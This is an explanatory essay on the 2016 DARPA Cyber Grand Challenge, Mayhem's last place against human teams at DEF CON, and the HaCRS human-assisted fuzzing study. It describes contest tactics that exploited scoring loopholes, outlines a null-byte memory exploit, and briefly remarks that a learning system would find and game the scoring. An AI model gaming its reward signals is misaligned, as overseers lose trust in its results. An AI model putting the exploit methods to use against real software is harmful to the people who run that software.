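Other machines followed simpler rules. Price and colleagues learned from interviews with the teams that one machine generally patched only after signs of a successful attack. At the last minute, its builders had removed the code that responded to poor availability, so it kept some patches that earned no points. Two other machines replaced services whether or not an opponent had attacked them. One replaced all but three of its services, and the other replaced about half.

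Shellphish had considered a cheaper way to predict attacks. If Mechanical Phish could exploit a service, its rivals probably could too, so it could attack first and patch afterwards. After the contest, the team calculated what this and two other strategies would have scored:

| Strategy for Mechanical Phish | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything, as it did | 254,452 | Third |
| Never patch, but keep attacking | 267,065 | Second |
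| Patch a service only after attacking it | 271,506 | First |
| Never patch or attack | 255,678 | Third |

The most successful attacker in the contest gained 11,387 points from its attacks, which is the difference between the scores for never patching and for doing nothing. It lost slightly more by patching, finishing 12,613 points below the score for never patching.

Davidson's figures for "defensive gains" agree closely. They appear to show how many points each machine gained or lost by defending, compared with leaving its services alone. Mechanical Phish gained 13,162 points on the services that someone exploited and lost 25,308 on the rest, a net loss of 12,146. Five of the seven machines had a net loss, while Xandra gained 1,630 points.

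Mayhem gained 8,372 points from defending, by far the most. It lost only 477 points on services that nobody exploited, little more than the loss from two offline rounds. Most of its ten patches must therefore have gone to services that rivals could exploit. This supports Rebert's account of how Mayhem chose its patches, although the outage also kept it from making unnecessary ones later.

Shellphish's claim to a possible first place is less secure than its claim to second. The calculation changes Mechanical Phish's score but not its rivals' scores, even though they could have exploited it more often and earned extra points if it had patched fewer services. Its hypothetical lead over Mayhem was 1,464 points, which Mayhem could have closed with about 44 more successful attacks. The never-patch strategy would have beaten Xandra by 5,029 points, and Xandra would have needed about 150 more successful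 attacks to close that gap.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues add that every team could identify a better strategy in hindsight. Before the contest, nobody knew how many services the machines would exploit. Mechanical Phish might have changed its strategy during the day, as it became clear that successful attacks were rare, but its builders had given it a fixed rule.

### Moves the rules allowed but did not intend

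Because failed attacks carried no penalty, a few machines sent generic attacks, including the random guesses at secret bytes described earlier, whenever they had no working exploit. Mayhem sent fake attacks on services it could not exploit, to give its rivals more traffic to sort through.

Mayhem also tried to make its rivals patch services unnecessarily. Its builders suspected that some machines would patch any service that crashed, so when Mayhem found a crash it could not turn into an exploit, it sent the crash anyway. An unnecessary patch could lose a rival 200 points, twice as much as a successful attack would usually take from it in one round. Rebert did not tell Vamosi whether the tactic worked on any rival.

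Another machine ended its attacks in endless loops, which could slow all the services on a victim's computer. This got around the cap on attacks per round, which the organisers had set to stop competitors from overwhelming each other's computers.

For example, if a loop reduced availability by 10 percent across 15 otherwise secure services, the victim would lose 300 points in a round, three times the usual loss from the attack itself. The victim would also struggle to find the cause, since the slow services were not the ones under attack. Price and colleagues called this a "Type 3 PoV" and a clever hack, and thought the idea had merit.

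For future contests, the organisers recommended leaving elapsed time out of the score, telling competitors exactly what is measured, and giving less weight to any measurement that varies too much between identical runs.

Price and colleagues also thought that running the authors' attacks in the final might have given the machines more reason to defend their services, and shown more of the patching ability seen in the qualifier. They recommended testing any scoring formula against imaginary teams that only attack, only defend or do nothing, as they had when designing the contest. In their example for the final, with two teams and no attacks, a team that did nothing scored the same as one that patched its service perfectly.

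## Mayhem against fourteen human teams

Mayhem had less than a day between its two contests. DARPA confirmed its victory at a ceremony on the morning of 5 August 2016, where the DEF CON organisers invited it to play. CTFtime (2016), a website that ranks capture-the-flag (CTF) teams, lists the human contest as starting at 18:00 UTC that day (11 a.m. in Las Vegas) and ending 51 hours later.

The organisers, LegitBS, announced at the close of DEF CON in 2015 that whichever machine won the Cyber Grand Challenge would play in their 2016 final.

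The fourteen human teams were among the best in the world. Six had won their places at other contests and eight through an online qualifier. The Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), from Carnegie Mellon University, solved every problem in that qualifier with almost six hours to spare. DEFKOR, a South Korean team, included a player who had earned $145,000 by breaking into three web browsers at another contest that year, according to Brumley. Walker, DARPA's programme manager, planned to watch the first few minutes most closely, because automation might have an advantage then.

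### A human contest in a machine's format

The DEF CON final was normally an attack-and-defence contest with a wide range of programs. To let Mayhem enter, LegitBS adopted the format of DARPA's contest, including DECREE and the interface through which the machines had sent and received data. Song (2016), in *Rise of the Machines*, a set of slides by a player on the runner-up team b1o0p, compares the two kinds of contest. The main differences, drawn from Song and LegitBS, were these:

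| | Usual attack-and-defence contest | DEF CON final in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Written for several types of processor | All written for DECREE, on one type of processor |
| Defence | Teams log in to their own server and replace files | Teams upload replacement binaries to the scoring system |
| Attack | Teams attack rivals directly, by hand or with a program | Teams upload proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), which the scoring system runs |
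| Evidence of success | A secret file that the organisers renew each round | Control of two registers, or a leak from the secret page |

The new format removed a lot of the work human teams normally did. They had no server to run, no stray processes to kill and no unfamiliar processors to learn. They also could not use what LegitBS called "superman defenses", such as running a vulnerable program inside a virtual machine so that an attacker could not reach the flag.

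All of this suited Mayhem, which its builders had designed only for DECREE. Teams only had to find, exploit and patch flaws in compiled programs, tasks that DARPA's contest had already scored. The result therefore doesn't show how Mayhem would have coped with the rest of a normal DEF CON final. The loss is also harder to excuse, because Mayhem did not lose on tasks it couldn't attempt.

The human teams had to adapt, but they had plenty of warning. LegitBS put two DECREE problems in its 2015 qualifier and more in the 2016 one, published the documentation, and promised a version of the machines' interface that people could use comfortably. The human teams also had a good deal of automation of their own. Eyre, a PPP player, told Vamosi in *The Hacker Mind Podcast* that the warning led the team to write its own analysis tools, including a small fuzzing system. Song's team built software to compare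 patched programs with the originals, search the recorded traffic and detect PoVs.

In comments on the 2016 qualifier collected by CTFtime (2016), several players complained about the lack of variety, and some said that the DECREE problems favoured teams that already knew the platform. PPP was one such team, as some of its members had spent two years building Mayhem. One of them, Ned, told Vamosi that the format had improved the contest by removing much of the usual randomness.

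### The corrected scores

LegitBS published these final scores after correcting a mistake in the way it had run the game:

| Place | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 |
| 4 | HITCON | 93,539 |
| 5 | KaisHack GoN | 91,331 |
| 6 | LC↯BC | 84,412 |
| 7 | Eat Sleep Pwn Repeat | 80,859 |
| 8 | binja | 80,812 |
| 9 | pasten | 78,518 |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 |
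| 11 | 9447 | 77,722 |
| 12 | Dragon Sector | 75,320 |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 |
| 14 | Samurai | 73,368 |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 |

Mayhem finished last, 1,321 points behind Samurai and 41,508 behind PPP. Communications of the ACM reports that the result neither surprised nor bothered Walker. He compared DARPA's contest to the first all-machine chess tournament, held in 1970, decades before chess programs reached the level of the best human players.

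The mistake concerned repeated attacks. The organisers had told some teams that the system would rerun a PoV in each round after its submission, but it did not do so during the contest. LegitBS later reran the game with the repeats included, which took longer than expected.

The rerun could correct the points but not the decisions that teams had made during the contest. A team that suffered one successful attack, which then seemed to stop, had little reason to take its service offline for a round to install a patch. In the rerun, the same attack could have succeeded against the unpatched service round after round. LegitBS did not say how much the correction changed any team's score.

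On ForAllSecure's podcast, Vamosi puts PPP at 133,000 points and Mayhem at 73,000, with the team above Mayhem only 300 points ahead. These figures differ from the official table, which Brumley, who headed the company, printed in 2018. They overstate PPP's score by more than 19,000 points and make the gap between Mayhem and the team above it less than a quarter of its true size.

### How much of the score came from staying online

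Mayhem scored 63 percent as many points as PPP. That makes the match look closer than it was, because the format rewarded teams just for keeping their programs running. In the machine final, a player that did nothing would have come third.

The DEF CON totals are enough to set a minimum for such a player, assuming that LegitBS used DARPA's scoring formula along with the rest of the format. An idle player whose programs work perfectly earns at least 100 of the 400 points available for each program in each round, so it would have finished with at least a quarter of the winner's score:

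113,555 ÷ 4 ≈ 28,389 points

Without those points, PPP would have 85,166 and Mayhem 43,658, or 51 percent as many.

The true minimum was almost certainly higher, because the calculation assumes that PPP earned full marks throughout, which would have required exploiting all fourteen rivals on every program in every round. If PPP instead averaged 300 points per service-round (one program in one round), the contest had about 379 service-rounds. An idle player would then have scored between 37,900 and 75,700 points, depending on how often some team had a working exploit. Mayhem would have averaged 190 points per service-round, slightly less than a secure program earns without attacking anyone.

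On those assumptions, Mayhem might even have scored less than an idle player, but the totals alone are not enough to tell. LegitBS's *DEF CON Capture the Flag 2016* (2016) links to the data from the final, and LegitBS promised complete records of both the original run and the rerun. With these, one could repeat the calculation that fuzyll made for the machine final.

The guaranteed points may also explain why Mayhem was sometimes ahead of human teams. LegitBS wrote that this happened many times during the game, and Brumley wrote that Mayhem was beating some teams on two of the three days. Alex Rebert, who captained Mayhem's team, told Vamosi that it was second or third from last for much of the contest, which put it ahead of one or two teams. It could have got there by hacking well, or by leaving its programs alone while a human team lost points because of a bad patch or a round offline.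 In the machine final, Mayhem had outscored most of its working rivals even though it had stalled.

### Who described the match

Most of the detailed accounts come from people who built Mayhem. Besides Rebert, Vamosi interviewed two men identified only as Tyler and Ned. *The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System* (Avgerinos, Brumley and colleagues, 2018) lists Tyler Nighswander and Ned Williamson among the system's authors. Both also played for PPP against Mayhem, with Nighswander as captain. Brumley was both PPP's faculty mentor and the head of ForAllSecure. Eyre played only for PPP, but the interview appeared on ForAllSecure's podcast.

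These people knew the machine best, and some of them were on the winning side. But they also had reasons to judge Mayhem generously. A technical fault is a more comfortable explanation for last place than a lack of ability, especially for a company that sells the system.

Song's account is a useful check on the builders' because b1o0p had no connection with ForAllSecure. Song's jobs on the team included handling the recorded traffic, where the builders say the worst fault occurred. The September 2016 slides say that the DEF CON platform did not match DARPA's and that the traffic was faulty for the first two days. Song regretted that there had been no fair match.

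### Fewer and harder programs

DARPA's final used 82 challenge sets in a little over nine hours, an average of about one every seven minutes. Nighswander remembered a dozen or fewer at DEF CON. Song counts eight, or about one for every six hours of the contest.

Nighswander described DARPA's programs as mostly easy to medium, with some slightly hard, and all the DEF CON programs as very hard. This is a player's impression, not a measurement, but Nighswander had worked closely with both sets.

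Having so few programs took away one of Mayhem's main advantages. Brumley credits machines with brute force and working at scale, and people with intuition about which parts of a program deserve attention. No human team could have studied 82 programs in nine hours, but with eight programs and more than two days, a team could assign several people to each one and rely on their intuition.

Mayhem also had a modest record against the easier programs in the machine final, where it exploited 11 of 82, or 13 percent. At that rate, it would have exploited one program out of eight at DEF CON. The comparison is rough, because Mayhem stalled halfway through the machine final and had far longer to work on each program at DEF CON. Still, the earlier results gave no good reason to expect it to exploit most of the DEF CON programs.

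It is unclear how many of the eight programs Mayhem exploited. Song mentions a claim that it solved seven but considers this probably false, because a single program often contained several flaws and a machine might find or patch one and leave the others open. Williamson's understanding was that Mayhem solved some of the problems but had trouble producing exploits. PPP's players remember it exploiting at least one program.

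### A separately built game server

According to Nighswander, DARPA's organisers had LegitBS build a completely different scoring system because they worried that details of their own might leak and reveal a weakness. The new system was supposed to accept the same requests and return the same kinds of data, so that Mayhem could use it without modification.

DARPA had been just as careful with its own finalists. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explain that the agency gave the finalists only a partial imitation of its game server, in case someone developed an attack on the real one. The imitation could start a game but could not run attacks, test patches, produce traffic or calculate scores. The finalists had to write those parts themselves from a specification, with no guarantee that their versions behaved like the original. LegitBS offered the human teams the same imitation to practise on.

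Mayhem's builders had tested their system against DARPA's real server in short practice sessions, but Nighswander said that nobody had a proper chance to test it against LegitBS's server before the contest. This is plausible, because the Cyber Grand Challenge winner became official only a few hours before play began. Williamson remembered several small configuration errors and still did not know how Mayhem would have done without them.

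DARPA's secrecy and the timetable were partly responsible. But the human teams also had to use a new server, and they could work out what a strange response meant.

### The swapped traffic records

One difference between the two servers was particularly damaging. It concerned the record each team received, in both contests, of the network traffic to and from its programs. Nighswander considered this record especially important for working out what a difficult program does, and Rebert said that many exploits in such contests come from analysing what other teams send.

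LegitBS's server swapped the sender and receiver in its traffic records, so an attack by PPP on Mayhem appeared as an attack by Mayhem on PPP. PPP's players noticed that the labels made no sense and reversed them. Mayhem's builders had written no code to look for mistakes in the game itself, so Mayhem used the labels as given and treated a program's replies as the input sent to it.

The mistake was trivial to correct once someone noticed it, but Mayhem could not detect it. Rebert spent much of one night during the contest changing Mayhem so it could analyse all the traffic. If Song is right that the fault lasted two days, Rebert fixed it on the second night, and Mayhem could benefit only on the final day.

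Rebert recalled that Mayhem then found a few more crashes, which mattered because there were so few programs. Turning a crash into an exploit took more work, and Rebert did not say how many of the crashes became exploits.

This repair also means Mayhem's entry was not fully autonomous. LegitBS congratulated it as the first autonomous system to play in the DEF CON final, but Nighswander said the organisers had relaxed the rules to let some people work on Mayhem's team. Rebert and a few colleagues sat with the machine and kept it running. In DARPA's contest the day before, the builders could not even get it rebooted.

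The server faults could easily explain why Mayhem finished last. On DARPA's scale, keeping a program secure for a round in which rivals would otherwise have exploited it is worth at least 100 points, so Mayhem could have passed Samurai by doing so about 13 times. Matching PPP would have taken the equivalent of about 415 such rounds. A few more crashes on the final day, or even from the start, seem unlikely to have closed that gap. The difficulty of the programs and the skill of PPP's players explain it better.

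### Patches that rivals copied

Opponents copied Mayhem's patches. As in DARPA's contest, any team could submit a rival's patch as its own, and LegitBS encouraged this in its guide to the format. The guide gave the example of a team that has already fixed a flaw but copies a rival's version because it runs faster and uses less memory.

Nighswander said PPP used Mayhem's patches many times. If a patch looked good, the players saw no reason to spend time writing their own. The main danger was a hidden back door, but they knew Mayhem did not add any. Its builders had considered adding one for DARPA's contest but decided against it because they feared it would go wrong.

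PPP also saw other teams running Mayhem's patches, though those teams could not have had the same inside knowledge. Song writes that a tool had rebuilt the whole binary of each Mayhem program, and that the programs were too difficult to reverse-engineer. Nighswander suspected that some teams copied a patch mainly because another team had already copied it.

Even so, expert players chose these patches in a contest where a broken service would have lost them points, which is decent evidence that the patches worked. It is weaker evidence that the patches were better than what the players could have written, because PPP's players copied them to save time. Time was scarce. With eight programs and fifteen teams, up to 120 copies could be in play at once, and Eyre said the team had to track everyone's patches to know which exploit to send to each team.

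Mayhem gained nothing from being copied. A rival that ran its patch was protected against attacks on the same flaw, including Mayhem's own.

### The null-byte exploit

Mayhem's most impressive attack used a flaw that PPP had found but thought hardly worth pursuing. The flaw let an attacker write a null byte (a byte of value zero) outside the memory where it belonged.

Programmers often make this mistake with text. In the C programming language, a null byte marks the end of a piece of text, so a 20-character name needs 21 bytes. If the program copies the name into a 20-byte buffer, the null byte overwrites the byte after the buffer.

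PPP's players could see how to crash the program this way. But a Type 1 PoV required control of the instruction pointer and another register, and here the attacker could not even choose the value of the one byte they wrote. Nighswander thought that it would be really annoying to turn this into an exploit, and learned only later how Mayhem had done it:

1. The null byte overwrote the lowest byte of an address that the program had stored.
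2. The program later used this address to restore some variables from the stack, an area of memory for temporary data.
3. Because the address was now wrong, the program restored the wrong variables.
4. With its variables scrambled, the program became vulnerable in a different way, and Mayhem exploited that second weakness.

For example, a null byte would change the made-up address BAAAAF5C to BAAAAF00, which is 92 bytes lower in memory. The attacker cannot choose where the new address points. But if the program has already stored some of the attacker's input there, it will load that input as if it were its own variables, so a single fixed byte can give the attacker influence over several values.

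Eyre remembered the attack from PPP's side. George Hotz, who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, was playing for PPP and had found a bug that looked annoying to exploit. He was still working on it when Mayhem began using it against PPP. Vamosi presents this and Nighswander's story as the same case, and Brumley also describes a flaw that Mayhem exploited before PPP could work out how.

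Brumley attributes the success to precision. Mayhem had to track the program's branches and the exact contents of its memory in more detail than a person could follow. Brumley also says Mayhem did this in a fraction of a second, but that time can hardly include the whole search and may refer only to the final calculation.

The attack is notable because building exploits was otherwise a weak point for the machines. Shellphish's system had a fixed list of techniques and could not prepare a program's memory before triggering a flaw. Mayhem used one flaw to set up a second attack before one of the best-known hackers in the world had finished. Williamson nevertheless thought people were most important in building exploits, because the methods change from year to year and someone has to teach the machine the new ones.

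## What people added to the machines

Mechanical Phish, like Mayhem, went from DARPA's contest to DEF CON. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that Shellphish was the only team to qualify for both events, so its members could play as a human team with Mechanical Phish as their assistant. If the machines lacked particular skills, adding people at particular points should show which ones.

When a member of Shellphish tried out a program by hand, Mechanical Phish recorded the session and used it as a starting point for its own search. Without a recorded session, it started its fuzzer from the word "fuzz". Shellphish improvised this link between people and machine, and a note in the code that Shoshitaishvili and colleagues published describes the component as "written under fire at DEFCON".

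To the team's surprise, Mechanical Phish often used inputs from its human teammates to get deep into a program, where it found flaws that the team believes the system could not have found alone. More than half of the vulnerabilities found by people and machine combined came from Mechanical Phish after it had used human input.

In slides for a talk given about an hour after the contest ended, Team Shellphish credited its machine with helping on five exploits and called the incompatibilities between interfaces "brutal". Colorguard, the team's tool for detecting leaks, solved one of the DEF CON programs. Neither account gives the total number of vulnerabilities, but "more than half" may describe only a handful. If the five exploits each used a different vulnerability, and those were all the machine found, the whole team found at most nine.

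Shellphish finished tenth of fifteen in LegitBS's final table, about 6,000 points ahead of Mayhem. In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, Vamosi wondered whether this meant combining people with a machine made little difference. Rebert, who captained Mayhem's team, replied that it is hard to tell whether such a hybrid does well because of its people or its system.

A mediocre result is also hard to interpret. Mechanical Phish could have lifted a weaker team to tenth place, or a stronger team could have lost time writing software for it during the contest. Scores in the middle of the table were also close, with only 796 points between ninth place and eleventh. Measuring what people add requires running the same machine on the same programs with and without them. Several members of Shellphish did this the following year.

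### Small tasks for untrained people

In *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues extended Mechanical Phish into a Human-assisted Cyber Reasoning System (HaCRS) that could request human help. Security experts normally run an analysis themselves and use tools for parts of it. HaCRS reversed these roles by running the analysis itself and assigning people "tasklets", small self-contained jobs that needed no knowledge of the rest of the system.

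The study tested one kind of tasklet, in which a person had to find an input that made a program run code no earlier input had reached. The instructions avoided technical terms and asked people to trigger new "functionality". The screen showed them:

- a short description of the program by its author
- records of earlier sessions, with the user's input and the program's replies in different colours
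- suggested inputs
- a terminal for using the program
- a score for new code reached, and a list of messages that the program had not yet printed

In the study's example, the program plays rock-paper-scissors and one of its messages is "YOU WIN!!!". Anyone who knows the game can work out how to make that message appear. The machine could find the message in the binary but had no information about what counts as winning.

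HaCRS used symbolic execution to make some of its suggestions. It looked for other values the program might accept in place of a word in the input, then compared them with text stored in the binary. With these suggestions and the other aids, people could try about twice as many inputs in programs with an obvious purpose before they stopped reaching new code, and nearly three times as many in the others.

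The fuzzer also altered inputs that people had typed, and the results became examples for the next person. Fuzzers often produce unreadable characters, so before anyone saw an input, a tool replaced as many of these as it could with readable ones without changing which code the input reached.

Most of the helpers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. The 183 workers needed a good record on earlier jobs but no knowledge of computer science. They completed 802 tasklets for $1 to $4 each, plus small bonuses. The researchers also recruited five "semi-experts", who knew programming but not security or program analysis.

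The researchers used 85 of the 250 Cyber Grand Challenge binaries as test programs, choosing those that a person could use by typing text, in some cases after HaCRS had translated the format. This left out about two-thirds of the binaries, and the results provide little evidence of how much untrained people could have helped with them.

### Winning a game of tic-tac-toe

One of the 85, NRFIN_00005, plays tic-tac-toe against the user. It shows the moves but not the board. After at least one round, typing "START OVER" at the menu crashes the program, while typing "PLAY AGAIN" does not immediately crash it.

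The workers followed the format for entering moves, won the first round quickly and typed "PLAY AGAIN". They had not found the flaw, but their input got through a whole round. HaCRS then replaced "PLAY AGAIN" with "START OVER" in that input, and the program crashed.

Neither the fuzzer AFL nor Driller, which added symbolic execution to AFL, won a single round of the game, because they could not produce enough correctly formatted moves in a row. Even with the format right, good and bad moves probably run much the same instructions, so AFL would have had little basis for choosing which to keep. A person doesn't need that feedback because they understand what the game is about.

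According to conference slides by Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, a solver can handle a check for a particular number or user name, but it struggles with a condition such as "the player has won", which depends on a sequence of sensible actions.

People also reached more code than the automated tools in programs that were not games. One program simulated ordering a pizza and required the user to choose the crust, then the cheese, then the toppings. People reached 52 percent of its code, and the tools reached 19 percent. In a small database program, people combined suggested keywords into valid commands and reached 55.5 percent of the code. The tools reached 12.1 percent and mostly explored different ways of entering an invalid command.

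### How many more flaws the system found

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues ran each combination of people and tools for eight hours and counted the programs it crashed:

| Combination | Programs crashed, out of 85 | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained workers alone | 0 | 47% |
| Workers and semi-experts | 1 | 47% |
| AFL alone | 28 | 43% |
| AFL and Driller | 36 | 45% |
| AFL and people | 48 | 52% |
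| AFL, Driller and people | 56 | 53% |

Adding people to the fully automated system raised the number of programs it crashed from 36 to 56. People also added 20 when Driller wasn't running. Driller added 8 with or without their help, which suggests that people and Driller mostly got the fuzzer past different obstacles.

Untrained workers reached slightly more code than AFL and Driller but crashed no programs on their own. The gain came from combining their work with the fuzzer's, because they used the programs more or less as intended and the fuzzer then tried thousands of unintended variations.

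All 20 additional crashes were in the 76 programs whose behaviour one of the researchers had judged meaningful to a person. That fits the explanation, but only four of the other nine programs were still uncrashed. Even if people had been as helpful with those four as they were elsewhere, there would have been about a one in ten chance of no new crashes.

People could also read descriptions of what each program was for, which the machine could not use. The study did not test people without these descriptions, so some of the benefit may have come from them rather than from intuition about the programs. A real analyst would often have a manual, though, so the advantage was not unrealistic.

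The researchers spent about $1,100 on the workers across all their experiments, or at most $55 for each additional crashed program. The best worker contributed to 28 crashes, including eight that the machine had not found by itself. The average worker contributed to 0.1 crashes that the machine had not found. The researchers did not test how many more crashes they would have found by spending the same money on computing time.

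The semi-experts made almost no difference to the overall results, but this doesn't show that expertise is unimportant. There were only five of them, and they produced 115 inputs, compared with more than 21,000 from the workers. The interface also hid most of what an expert could have used, and feedback emails suggested that technically minded people became frustrated and gave up sooner. At least one of the semi-experts still found a flaw without the machine's help, by creating a variable with a blank name in a calculator program.

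The study counted crashes, which was the standard for the 2015 qualifier. The tic-tac-toe program crashed because it tried to use memory address zero, a mistake that often gives an attacker no control. Nobody tested how many of the 20 additional crashes could have become PoVs.

### Brumley's comparison of people and machines

Brumley, who led the company behind Mayhem, credits people with abstraction, intuition and creativity, and machines with precision, brute force and scalability.

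Brumley uses "abstraction" to mean people's ability to ignore details and think about what a program is doing. Mayhem's null-byte exploit came from the opposite strength, precision. Brute force works better once a person has used intuition to pick out a suspicious part of the code for the machine to focus on.

On creativity, Brumley argues that a machine looks only for the kinds of flaw someone has programmed it to find, while people can invent new kinds of attack. In a timing attack, for example, the attacker learns something about a secret from how long a program takes to respond. Once people have programmed a machine to look for such a flaw, it can check far more programs than they could. Mayhem's survey of Debian software cost 28 cents per new bug.

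These are an experienced observer's judgements, not measurements, and they suit a company that sells a machine for doing the bulk of the work. The HaCRS results support the idea that brute force works better after a person has shown the machine where to go. But they suggest that some of the useful intuition is not unique to hackers, since the workers only had to understand games and menus. The study did not test creativity in Brumley's sense. A system that looks for crashes would not have detected a timing attack even if a worker had stumbled on one.

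### Which human contributions the experiments measured

The HaCRS experiment measured how much it helps to understand what a program is for. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues expected researchers to automate this kind of intuition eventually, but in 2017 they did not know what form that would take.

People can also decide which program to study, which crash to pursue and whether to submit a patch. HaCRS left these decisions to software. "Rise of the HaCRS" suggests that experts could later advise on strategy, assess patches, and modify crashing inputs to give an attacker more control, but it does not test any of these ideas.

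Human judgement does not always improve strategy. The members of Team Shellphish decided that Mechanical Phish should patch everything in DARPA's final, and they admit they based the decision on "fast-and-loose calculations". A person watching the scores might have reversed it during the day, but nobody has measured how much that would have helped.

In a more recent study, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest an assistant that used large language models, then studied the 2,299 messages in the resulting conversations. Participants gave the assistant larger tasks as the contest went on. The main obstacle was often their vague requests and failure to supply context, rather than the model's reasoning.

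The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new puzzles. The strongest scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points at a cost of $96.32. That was enough for second place, ahead of most of the human-led teams.

This test differed from DEF CON in 2016. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and only three rated as experts in such contests. The puzzles were independent, so nobody had to defend a program or decide when a patch was worth the downtime. The second-place agent was also the best of 12 combinations of software and model. Some puzzles that required extensive interaction with the computing environment were hard for the agents but manageable for people. Even so, the study shows that human direction can hold a capable system back. Shellphish had by then returned to full autonomy with ARTIPHISHELL, which the ACTION AI Institute lists among the seven finalists in DARPA's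 AI Cyber Challenge.

None of these experiments measured how well people notice that the rules or data are wrong. The clearest example of this from 2016 is Rebert's overnight fix for the swapped traffic records at DEF CON. A HaCRS worker could not have made that fix, because the interface only let workers send input to one program.

*A Look at Resilience Breakdowns of Human assisted Cyber Reasoning Systems* describes how CHECRS, a successor to HaCRS, failed when it received faulty data in a later DARPA programme, Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security. Every description of a target program had been correct during development, but in the test some gave the wrong port, the number that identifies a program's network connection. Other programs arrived without the file permissions they needed to run.

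A person could easily have corrected either fault, and CHECRS had human assistants, but the system had no means of alerting them to a problem and they could not change the data. Only its builders could have repaired the permissions, and they were not assisting it. Rebert could help Mayhem because he could see the bad records and rewrite the code that read them.

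## What the gap says about checkable subtasks and end-to-end skill

Mayhem won a contest in which software judged every move, then finished last against human teams in a contest with the same format. The people who ran the contests, built the machines and studied the scores have offered overlapping explanations, but each implies different requirements for a later system to do better.

### A prototype that its sponsor expected to lose

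Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, told Communications of the ACM that the goal was for "some descendent of this technology" to compete someday with the world's best, as Deep Blue had in chess. His model was the all-machine chess tournament of 1970, held 27 years before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By that standard, the machines' loss at the first attempt shows only that the technology was new.

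Walker expected Mayhem to finish last before the match began, which gives this explanation some support. It also fits the contest's modest aim of showing that a machine could find, exploit and patch flaws for a day without help. But it would fit almost any defeat, whether by 1,000 points or 40,000, and it does not show which skill Mayhem lacked.

The chess comparison may also be too favorable, because a chess program has complete and reliable information about the board, while Mayhem received traffic records with the sender and receiver swapped and had no way to detect the error.

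### Good parts without judgement to connect them

Mayhem's builders gave a more specific explanation. Rebert told Vamosi that machines are "not very flexible". In the strongest version of this argument, Mayhem's parts worked well. Rivals copied its patches, and it exploited a difficult flaw before PPP's players could. But it failed when something happened that its builders had not planned for.

Williamson also said that tools for finding flaws look for signals that people have chosen in advance, such as a crash. He gave the example of address randomisation, a defence that moves a program's data around in memory so that an attacker does not know which address to target. An attacker can get past it by using a second flaw to leak one of the addresses. In his view, a machine can do this only if a person has encoded that a leaked address is useful.

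This explains the swapped records better than Walker's account does. It also explains why Mechanical Phish kept patching everything when successful attacks turned out to be rare. But "flexible" is hard to define. A simple test would have exposed the swapped records. DECREE programs normally gave the same reply to the same input, so Mayhem could have replayed some recorded inputs and compared the replies with the recorded ones. Very few would have matched.

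Mayhem did not run this test because nobody had expected to need it. A person who sees strange data can invent a test on the spot. That ability is probably the most precise description of what the builders thought Mayhem lacked.

### A match on unequal terms

Rebert, one of Mayhem's builders, also called the match "not an entirely fair comparison", and Song, who played for the runner-up, agreed. Mayhem had faced much harder programs than in DARPA's final, and it had received faulty data for most of the match.

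These conditions could easily explain the last-place finish, but not the much larger gap to PPP, whose players had to cope with the same faulty data.

Whether the match was unfair depends on what it was supposed to measure. The faulty records spoiled it as a measure of how well Mayhem could analyse a compiled program. But coping with them was part of testing whether Mayhem could carry through a whole attack and defence, since real intruders and defenders also work with bad data.

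### Systems that were not ready

fuzyll's calculation that a player who did nothing would have come third in the machine final suggests a blunter explanation. The systems were incomplete, and much of what they did lost them points. fuzyll suspected that teams had put too little work into attacking and into keeping their services available because they were unsure of the final's rules, and expected the problem to shrink as systems improved.

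This fits many of the failures described earlier, including Mayhem's outage and the stray line of code that stopped Mechanical Phish from attacking a whole class of programs. Better testing could have caught both. But the idle player's rank also depended on the scoring rules. Even with every bug fixed, Mechanical Phish would still have had only a fixed list of ways to exploit a crash.

If the systems were only unfinished, careful engineering should have closed the gap. But if they lacked flexible judgement, even a well-tested system should have kept failing in situations its builders had not foreseen.

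### Checks that filter and checks that teach

The 2016 contest tested only one of two ways to use an automatic check. The machines used checks mainly to filter the candidate inputs, exploits and patches that human-written methods produced.

Some of these filters also guided a search. AFL, for example, kept inputs that reached new code and altered them to make more. But it used the same rules to alter inputs for the next program, so the machine had collected useful inputs for one program without getting better at analysing programs in general.

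The people who built the machines did improve. Shellphish's members, for example, refined their methods after the qualifier and could then crash many more of the same programs. The air gap prevented this kind of learning during the final.

A check can also be a training signal, from which the system itself learns. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which works on a model whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values:

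1. The model attempts a task, such as writing an input that exploits a program.
2. Software runs the attempt and gives it a score.
3. The training procedure adjusts the model's values to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
4. The model attempts more tasks, and the process repeats.

A model trained on many checkable tasks can learn methods that nobody wrote for it. Mayhem's builders instead used checks to sort the output of their own methods. Its defeat therefore doesn't show what a system could learn from the same checks, and is weak evidence about the limits of checkable tasks.

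Training also requires a better check than filtering does, because rewarding a bad patch makes the system more likely to write others like it, whereas accepting one in a filter leads to a single bad submission.

The 2016 scoring had weaknesses that a learning system would probably have found, since the human competitors found several of them. Figures from fuzyll imply that no machine had a working exploit in about 82 percent of service-rounds. A system that learned from the next round's score would soon have stopped patching, because a patch took a service offline immediately and improved the score later, if at all.

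Strategy could be checked, because the final score measured it and Team Shellphish could calculate afterwards how several other strategies would have done. But the feedback on strategy was worse than the feedback on attacks. A machine got the result of an attack within a round or so, and it could launch tens of thousands of them. It played only one full game, and the result came at the end, mixed with measurement errors and the effects of six rivals' choices.

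A machine could have practised strategy in thousands of simulated games, but only against simulated rivals. If those rivals had been as strong as Shellphish expected, the practice would have led Mechanical Phish to patch too much, as it did in the actual contest.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest for autonomous systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, gives some idea of which explanation was right. It also banned human help, but the seven finalists in 2025 received source code instead of binaries, taken from real open-source projects in C and Java. The largest project, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines of code.

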